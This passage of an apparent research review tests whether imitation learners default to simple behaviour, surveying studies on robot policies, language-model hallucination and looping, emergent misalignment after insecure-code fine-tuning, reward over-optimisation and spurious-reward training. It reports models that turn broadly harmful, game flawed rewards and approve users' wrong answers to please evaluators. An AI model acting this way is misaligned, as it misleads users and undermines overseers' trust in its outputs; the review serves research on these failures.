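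Other researchers add a preference for simplicity on purpose. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, want robots to learn what a clumsy human teacher meant to show, without copying the mistakes. Their method lets the learner replace each demonstrated action with any other action within a chosen radius, and favours simple policies. "Simple" here means confident and consistent, which isn't the same as having a short program. A larger radius gives a simpler policy that may depart further from the demonstrations. They don't rely on ordinary behavioural cloning to find the simple policy by itself, because they think it tries to match the teacher's errors as well.

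In the clearest test with unfamiliar images, a robot policy fell back on replaying its training movements rather than producing a constant or average output. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a robot arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They used a diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a sequence of movements. They then moved the cup to new positions, added distracting objects and showed the robot pictures of a cat and a dog. They scored each response by its distance to the nearest training sequence, so that an exact replay scored 1 and a path halfway between the two nearest sequences scored 0.5. The scores stayed close to 1, and with unfamiliar images the policy usually replayed one or two particular sequences.

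He and colleagues conclude that the policy works like a lookup table. It did not average the demonstrations, which would have produced a path that matched none of them, or sample from the training data, which would have produced all 30 sequences about equally often. They do not claim that the replayed movement suits the situation. Such policies can memorise their data because they have only 30 demonstrations and, typically, more than 100 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to models trained on much more data.

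A program that describes reaching for and grasping a cup from scratch would be long, but picking one of 30 such movements that a policy has already memorised takes only about five bits. Replaying a memorised movement can therefore be consistent with a simplicity prior if the prior measures description length relative to what the policy has learned. But by that measure, familiar behaviour of almost any complexity can count as simple, while silence has no such advantage if no demonstrator was ever silent.

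## How language models act when training gives no clear answer

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it has much more to fall back on than a robot policy that has memorised a few movements from 30 demonstrations. Pretraining on that writing is a form of imitation from human demonstrators, without reward, which makes language models useful for testing the strong simplicity claim.

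Training can leave a language model without a clear answer for two reasons. The model may lack a fact, as when someone asks about an author who never appeared in its training text. Or several rules may fit every example in its fine-tuning data but give different outputs on other inputs.

### From repetition to invention

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied missing knowledge by asking models for more facts than exist. They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and prompted models to continue a list of 25, so a model that ran out of correct answers had to do something else. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five.

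A model might repeat an item it has already given or invent a plausible but false one, which researchers call hallucination. It might also produce degenerate text, which follows a fixed pattern with small changes, such as a series of web addresses that differ only in their last letter. Ivgi and colleagues regard repetition as the simplest of these fallback behaviours, followed by degenerate text and then hallucination. Most of their tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token to which it assigns the highest probability.

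The Pythia models allow the cleanest comparison across sizes because they were all trained on the same data in the same way. Smaller Pythia models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones did so less, giving more correct answers but also more made-up ones. Similarly, a model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself after training on two to four billion tokens, then made up more answers as training continued. Instruction fine-tuning also usually shifted models from repetition towards made-up answers, although the largest Llama 3 model often stopped early or changed the subject.

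Ivgi and colleagues took questions from another collection and replaced the subjects with made-up names, so that the questions had no correct answers. One prompt asked for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, who doesn't exist. None of the Pythia models abstained. Those with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, and larger ones invented over 30%.

In its plainest form, the strong simplicity claim predicts that an imitator without an answer will do whatever is simplest. Repeating a line takes only a short program, so repetition should remain the usual fallback as models improve, but the better imitators repeated themselves less. Stopping is even simpler, since it takes a single end-of-text token, and it is the closest equivalent to the teacher's silence. Yet the Pythia models invented facts about made-up people instead of stopping.

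The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. A list whose heading mentions 25 items usually has 25, so stopping early would be poor imitation, even if it is simpler to describe. But when Ivgi and colleagues left out the number, the larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items than the smaller ones (9.7 on average, compared with 16.4) and invented more (6.2, compared with 2.9).

Within a single long output, the order reverses. Pythia-12B usually began with correct answers, then gave invented ones and ended with repetitions, and the other models followed the same pattern. Some of this is unavoidable, because the first item in a list can't be a repetition and there are at most 15 correct answers. The score for testing the order is also doubtful as printed, because it would be highest for a list that began with repetitions and ended with correct answers, so the plotted sequences are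 better evidence of the direction.

Biographies of little-known people declined in a similar way, even though the models had no list to fill. In Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, distinct tokens typically make up 70% to 80% of the total. In the biographies from weaker models, that share fell below 50% after about 150 tokens. A model can therefore fall into simple behaviour late in an output even when it doesn't start that way. The ideal imitator in the theorem about new events behaves similarly, since each silence makes it expect another.

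The decoding method also affects which fallback appears. When Ivgi and colleagues sampled tokens more randomly, Pythia-12B repeated itself less, invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Suppose a model gives repetition a probability of 40% and divides the other 60% among a hundred possible inventions. Greedy decoding will produce a repetition every time, but sampling will produce an invention 60% of the time. The strong claim is about how often behaviours appear in samples, so results from greedy decoding can make it look better supported than it is.

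Ivgi and colleagues also looked for passages copied word for word from the training data and found none, so these models, unlike the robot arm, didn't replay their training data.

### Loops in newer models

Repetition has become less common but hasn't disappeared. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case of runaway repetition in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it describes as uncommon. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs from models that received no topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes outputs from DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Phi-4 that mention a reason to stop, such as confusion, and then continue. One Nemotron model wrote that asking for clarification was the right response but produced more analysis instead.

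The best recent evidence about models trained by imitation comes from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Several of the models in the study had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's written reasoning. The researchers gave the models problems from an American high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. The student looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

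A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in learning. They illustrate one source of error with a short calculation. At some step, the teacher goes back over old ground with probability p and makes progress with probability 1 − p. The right way forward depends on the context, but the student can't tell which of n possible moves it is. The predictions that fit the data best are then

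probability of going back = p

probability of each forward move = (1 − p) / n

In one experiment, small transformers learned to find a route through a graph with five branches. The demonstrations went back 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and split the other 70% evenly among the five forward moves, so each forward move had a probability of 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the most likely move, so a student that uses it will always go back, even though the demonstrations went forward 70% of the time. This is the optimal constant solution from the last section, applied to a single decision.

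If the student samples its moves instead, it goes back 30% of the time, as often as the demonstrations did. The excess comes from greedy decoding, so the calculation doesn't show that imitators choose easy actions more often than their teachers, which the strong claim requires. As with any optimal constant, an action that never appears in the demonstrations does not become more frequent.

Pipis and colleagues found that loops can also arise when no action is hard to learn. Small errors recur at similar points in the reasoning, so the model keeps making the same choice, and each repetition makes the next more likely. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) attributes repetition to several mechanisms and notes that training text often contains a lot of it. A loop therefore does not always mean that an uncertain model has chosen the simplest behaviour.

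Evidence on how often newer models invent facts is mixed. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often models made unsupported claims in long answers to factual questions. On one benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate rose from 63% at the start of a response to about 72% by the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's rate rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The larger Pythia models invented more because they were asked for facts that didn't exist, so knowing more couldn't help them. Chakrabarti didn't measure repetition, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the order that Ivgi and colleagues found.

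### Defaults learned from unfamiliar examples

Fine-tuning can also teach a model what to do when it lacks a fact. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note that some fine-tuning questions are about things the model didn't learn in pretraining. The model can't work out the answers to these questions, but it can reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually get. The best it can do is the single fixed prediction that minimises loss on only the unfamiliar examples, which the researchers call a "blind guess". Familiar examples have much less influence on this default because the pretrained model can already handle them.

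Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. They trained one model on a dataset whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. They trained a second on a dataset where the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second model's moved towards 50% B and 50% C.

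They also fine-tuned three models on trivia questions and changed only which examples had "I don't know" as the answer.

| Examples with "I don't know" as the answer | What the model did as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| None | Gave more and more wrong answers |
| The unfamiliar ones | Said "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number, chosen at random | Said "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |

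The last two models behaved differently because their fine-tuning data paired "I don't know" with different questions. The phrase appeared equally often in both sets of data, so its frequency and simplicity can't explain the difference. A preference for simplicity might help explain why a model treats all unfamiliar questions the same way, but the fine-tuning data determined how it treated them.

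When Kang and colleagues trained models with rewards instead of target answers, the models' default response to unfamiliar questions became whichever one earned the most on average across those questions. With four options, a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, random guessing earns −1.75 on average. The models guessed when abstaining earned −3 and abstained when abstaining earned 0.

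Reward models, which learn to score responses, also have defaults of this kind. If the unfamiliar responses in a reward model's training data are all correct, it will tend to score any unfamiliar response as correct. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues trained the reward model on responses sampled from the same pretrained model it was built on. These responses were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, so the reward model learned to give low scores there. In generated film and book plots, 45% of facts were true after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 54% after training with a standard reward model and 80% with theirs.

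The unfamiliar questions in these tests all resembled the fine-tuning questions in style. Kang and colleagues treat queries unlike anything in the fine-tuning data as a separate case, and say these tend to produce nonsense. Their results therefore apply more directly to a teacher facing a question on an unknown topic than to one facing a new kind of student.

### When narrow data fit a broad rule

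Fine-tuning data can also be ambiguous when the model has all the facts it needs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is known as emergent misalignment.

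The harmful answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards for their interesting results, so the 6% figure is the better guide to how common the effect was.

At least two rules fit the training data. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when someone asks for code and otherwise behave as before. The broad rule is to act like someone who is willing to harm the user. Both rules produce insecure code in every training example, and they produce different behaviour only on questions the data didn't include.

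Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the users asked for insecure code for a security course. Most of the broad effect disappeared. The code was nearly the same, so a preference for simple code can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that an ordinary helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a user who asked for it, so the model could fit the data without learning a rule about harming people.

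If models do prefer the simpler rule, "simple" has to mean simple given what they learned in pretraining. Describing a malicious person from scratch takes far longer than describing a few common security flaws, but fine-tuning may only need to select a character the model can already imitate.

The earlier analysis of myopic imitators treats fine-tuning as adding a short program that calls functions from pretraining, so we can compare two rules by how many bits each adds. Suppose the broad rule needs 10 bits to select a malicious character, while the narrow rule needs 12 bits to select the security flaws and 5 more to restrict them to code, for a total of 17. The broad rule then has 2^7, or 128, times the prior weight of the narrow one. If another model has no ready-made malicious character and needs 200 bits to describe one, the same data will lead it to the narrow rule.

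### Evidence that models reuse what pretraining taught them

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports signs of such a ready-made character in GPT-4o. The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the model on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pretraining text. One feature corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

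Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by rewarding incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written response, so they take the result as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This is close to saying that broad misalignment has a short description relative to pretraining.

Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random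 directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

The result is strong evidence that broad misalignment relies on something the model already had. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show why training favoured the broad rule over the narrow one. Nadaf also started from an instruction-tuned model, so the structure may have come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining. In his own fine-tuning runs, models trained on the educational control gave more misaligned answers than models trained on the insecure code (4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of the original result.

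Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a narrower rule by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run that fitted the training data as well as the others behaved clearly better outside that data. In other tests, a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers would be afterwards. The harmfulness of the answers therefore depends on both the original model and the fine-tuning data.

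Zhang and colleagues also found some broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, although the most downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers were presumably mostly good, so a rule about harming people can't fully explain the misalignment. Fine-tuning of any kind may weaken earlier safety training and so cause some of the effect.

How broadly misalignment spreads also seems to depend on how many parameters fine-tuning can change. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the rank from 1 to 64 brought broad misalignment close to zero while insecure coding increased. This fits a trade-off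 in description length, because a small addition may have to reuse an existing character, whereas a larger one has room for a separate coding habit. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after insecure-code training that could change all the weights, so the broad effect does not require a small addition.

### Evidence against a general preference for the broad rule

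Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. This suggests that the broad rule isn't simpler for every pretrained model. Larger models may represent human characters more compactly, which would make the broad rule simpler for them. This would parallel the Pythia results, in which larger models used more elaborate fallbacks. But size could matter for other reasons, and Schreiber and Goldstein didn't measure description length.

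The order of learning is harder to reconcile with a preference for the broad rule. On average, models had learned 93% of the insecure coding task before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any broad misalignment. If the broad rule had the shorter description, we would expect models to learn it early, from few examples. Nadaf reports that the first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely, slightly more than the first step on the educational version did. But a first step on harmless conversation had at least as strong an effect as one on insecure code, so this is weak evidence that models learn the broad rule first.

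Changing the pretraining text about AI had little effect on the outcome. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models trained on different amounts and kinds of such text. All four, including those trained on more text about well-behaved AI, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. The rest of their training text presumably still included many malicious people, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model with no such character to imitate would learn the narrow rule.

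Training on the educational control also changed models more than the original result suggested. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original version. They also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions when a system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. These models seem to have learned a rule between the narrow and broad ones, which applies to many subjects but mainly in contexts that resemble the training prompts, so testing with only ordinary questions would have missed it.

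Because so many outcomes are possible, explaining them by simplicity relative to pretraining can easily become circular unless researchers estimate how simple each rule is for the pretrained model before fine-tuning. Nadaf's extracted directions and the measurements by Zhang and colleagues are steps towards such estimates, but neither gives the length of a rule in bits.

### Ruling out rival explanations for lost ability

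The source of the training examples can also change what a model learns from them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on educational insecure code and tested them in an educational context. They gave misaligned answers 7.3% of the time when another model had written the code, but 0.05% of the time when the code came from the model being trained.

Training on another model's outputs can also make a model worse at reasoning. In experiments posted online in 2026, researchers fine-tuned student models on other models' responses to general chat requests. The students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following instructions, but some did much worse on mathematics problems that need long chains of reasoning. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference. The researchers compared four explanations for the decline by working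 out what each predicts.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student copies a weaker teacher | A stronger teacher does no harm | Qwen models got worse even after training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Text that the student finds hard to predict disrupts its weights | Less predictable text does more harm | Lists of numbers were less predictable than chat responses but did much less harm |
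| Training adds noise to the whole model | The student gets worse in every context | After training with two labels in the prompts, the student got worse under only one of them |
| The student adopts a style it reasons badly in | Restoring its own style restores its ability | Training on a few of its own earlier chat responses usually recovered most of the loss |

The researchers tentatively favour the last explanation. They also found that the student's performance improved quickly when they started its answers with text from its original version. Students that reason before answering lost less ability when the researchers trained only their final answers. The researchers consider these results weak individually but persuasive together. The exceptions came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When training changed all its weights, it got worse under both labels, and training on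 its own earlier responses didn't fully restore it.

The student's apparent loss of ability is better explained by it carrying its teacher's style into mathematics, where the training data gave no examples, than by a fallback to simpler reasoning. A model that had lost the ability to reason wouldn't regain it from a few ordinary chat responses. The data fit both a narrow rule, to write like the teacher in chat, and a broad one, to write like the teacher everywhere, and many of the students seem to have learned the broad one.

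## How reward can produce the same behaviour

The strongest version of the reward account explains the behaviour without a simplicity prior. Training finds whatever behaviour scores best, and when the reward is flawed, that behaviour is often crude.

### From the base policy to the trained policy

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward / β), follows from a short derivation. Write π for the trained policy, π₀ for the base policy and r(x) for the reward of response x. The objective is

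J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

The reward r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The values of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't generally sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide each value by Z to get a probability distribution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

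Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence.

Suppose a customer-service model can answer a complaint in three ways, including a poem and the single word "Sorry", and a faulty reward function gives "Sorry" the maximum score. The table uses invented numbers and β = 0.05. The last column shows what happens if the poem and "Sorry" swap rewards.

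| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Probability after training | After swapping the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 98.99% | 0.4 | 5.7% | 0.06% |
| Poem about the customer | 1% | 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.94% |
| "Sorry" | 0.01% | 1.0 | 93.9% | under 0.0001% |

"Sorry" becomes the dominant reply even though the base policy made the poem a hundred times more likely. A simplicity prior can't be responsible, because the poem is the more elaborate of the two unusual replies. After the swap, the poem becomes just as dominant. The KL penalty does little to prevent either outcome. Moving to "Sorry" adds about 8.4 nats of KL divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.42, but the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.96.

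If β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or splits it among responses that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They cite cases in translation, summarisation and dialogue where training with rewards made text less fluent and less varied.

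A lack of variety in a model's output is poor evidence of a bias towards short descriptions, because the one response left after collapse may be long and intricate.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is a risk when the reward comes from a model trained to predict which responses people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by treating a large reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgement. They used this model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies.

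The true reward rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found that its change under reinforcement learning followed

R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, 1.8 above where it started. By 148 nats the whole gain has gone.

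They found a similar curve for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They chose the curve's formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The divergence in best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so these two limits correspond to about 6 and 10 nats.

Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the true reward then rises by half as much as the score, so it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.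 Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and reward models trained on more data, gave better results. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at almost the same KL divergence, and had about the same gap between proxy and true reward. The larger effect of the reward model favours the reward account, but the evidence is limited because the study compared only two policy sizes and didn't vary how strongly the policies favoured simple behaviour.

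Cohen and colleagues offer their theorem about new events as one explanation for policies with high proxy reward and low true reward at a moderate KL divergence. Errors in the reward model explain why some responses score too highly. If those responses are simple, the theorem would explain why a policy can produce them with so little divergence.

In Gao's experiments, the penalty raised policies' proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve their true reward, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend heavily on training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that Korbak's result probably doesn't exactly hold when developers limit the divergence by stopping early instead of using an explicit penalty.

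The same KL limit also restricts some methods more than others. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach similar scores, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

### Why rewarded behaviour often looks simple

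A flaw in a reward often concerns a single feature, such as length or agreement with the user. Behaviour that exploits the flaw exaggerates that feature, and can look simple because the flaw is simple. An imitator with no preference for short descriptions would learn the same behaviour once training rewarded it for exploiting the flaw.

Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as length. This suggests that limited capacity can make a model more likely to exploit a simple flaw, so reward and a preference for simplicity may jointly produce the behaviour.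 Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue that training can correct scattered mistakes in feedback but tends to preserve systematic ones, because when mistakes are systematic, a simple rule such as agreeing with the user explains much of the feedback. They tested this with a small Qwen model that judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The model earned a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and s for approving it, where s was a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily flattery swayed the evaluator.

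If s is spread evenly over that range, approving a wrong answer earns as much on average as correcting it, so the reward favours neither. The model's false-positive rate (how often it approved wrong answers) was 47.4% before training and 47.9% afterwards. Harris and colleagues then trained other copies with a label in each prompt describing how suggestible the evaluator was. When the label described an evaluator that flattery couldn't sway, these copies had an average false-positive rate of 21.6% in testing, although three of the nine runs kept the original behaviour.

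In this experiment the model mostly changed its behaviour when it could tell that honesty earned more reward, as the reward account predicts. When the rewards were equal, it kept the habit it started with. That habit happens to be simple, but the experiment doesn't show whether it persisted for that reason or because the model already had it.

### Large errors at little KL

Over-optimisation in Gao's experiments involved substantial KL divergence from the base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can also gain an enormous measured reward while staying almost identical to the base policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

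The result depends on how often the base policy produces responses whose scores are far too high. The probability of an error larger than t eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t in a heavy-tailed distribution, but at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed one.

Suppose the base policy produces an error larger than t with probability 1/t² in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in a light-tailed one. A new policy copies the base policy, except that it produces such errors with probability 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The table gives the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy.

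| Error size t | How often the new policy exceeds it | Heavy-tailed case | Light-tailed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can make its divergence arbitrarily small by targeting errors that are larger but rarer. The average measured reward stays high, but the true quality of the responses is no better than before. In the light-tailed case, the same gain in measured reward always requires about 10 nats of divergence.

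The argument depends only on the rewards and base probabilities of responses, not on their simplicity. The responses with the largest errors may be short or extremely elaborate. The result is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a KL penalty fails only because imitators leave too much probability on simple behaviours.

The formula for π* also doesn't work for heavy-tailed rewards, because the sum Z is infinite for every β. There is then no best policy, and training could always improve the objective further. A real language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible responses, so Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if its values get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern over their actual range.

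They examined two reward models for signs of this. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They then searched for text that Starling would score highly, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, but would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats because the chat model was so unlikely to write it.

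These tests suggest that the effect wasn't a problem for the reward models of the time. Developers can also prevent it by capping the reward, as they do when an answer scores either 0 or 1. And the policies in the proof misbehave very rarely, so heavy tails at a tiny KL divergence can't explain why a strange behaviour becomes a model's usual response. In the customer-service example, making "Sorry" the usual reply took a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, even though the rewards were all between 0 and 1.

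Kwa and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to settle on these near-copies of the base policy. They think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true quality could improve too. They also prove that quality can rise without limit as β shrinks if errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. But they acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

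### Improvement from random rewards

Since 2025, much of the debate has concerned rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The most surprising results came from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

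| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards improved accuracy almost as much as correct ones. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. When a coin toss sets the rewards, each answer is as likely to score above the average as below it, so these changes should cancel out.

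The formula for π* also predicts no change. Every response has the same expected reward, so every base probability gets the same multiplier, and the best policy is the base policy. The improvement must therefore come from how training works in practice.

Shao and colleagues traced much of it to the model's existing tendency to write code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

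The researchers tested whether the code caused the improvement by making models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python", without training them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which never wrote code for these problems by itself, fell by 21.6 points. Random rewards also failed to help the Llama and OLMo 2 models in the study, and sometimes made them worse.

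Training thus amplified a behaviour already present in the base model that the reward did not specifically favour. This complicates the reward account, because a behaviour can spread during training with rewards without earning more reward than the alternatives. It doesn't show a preference for simplicity either. Writing a program and imagining its output is a fairly elaborate way to do arithmetic, and it differed from the alternatives in how often the model already did it.

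### The dispute over the cause

Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was clipping, a rule that stops an update once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion. This allows larger increases for tokens that are already likely. With a 20% limit, a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one of 80% can rise to 96%. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though individual runs sometimes got much better or worse by chance. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, they give clipping as the explanation and say such gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

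In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. They found that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but that predictability alone doesn't make it more accurate. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. On their account, a stronger model benefits because fewer of its answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

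Alternatively, Qwen may have already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly made arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding the opposite of correctness made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers, which would mean that the habit amplified by training was partly memory.

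Some of the improvement may also come from how researchers measured the models' initial accuracy, since a low starting score would make any training look more effective. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared accuracies reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text can raise its initial accuracy.

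Memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on synthetic problems. The researchers compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one saved at the end of pretraining and the other after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, which added about 0.1% to the training text. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

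| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more even when both versions learned from the same answers and rewards. The number of wrong answers that random rewards reinforced therefore can't explain the difference, so Chen's account is at least incomplete.

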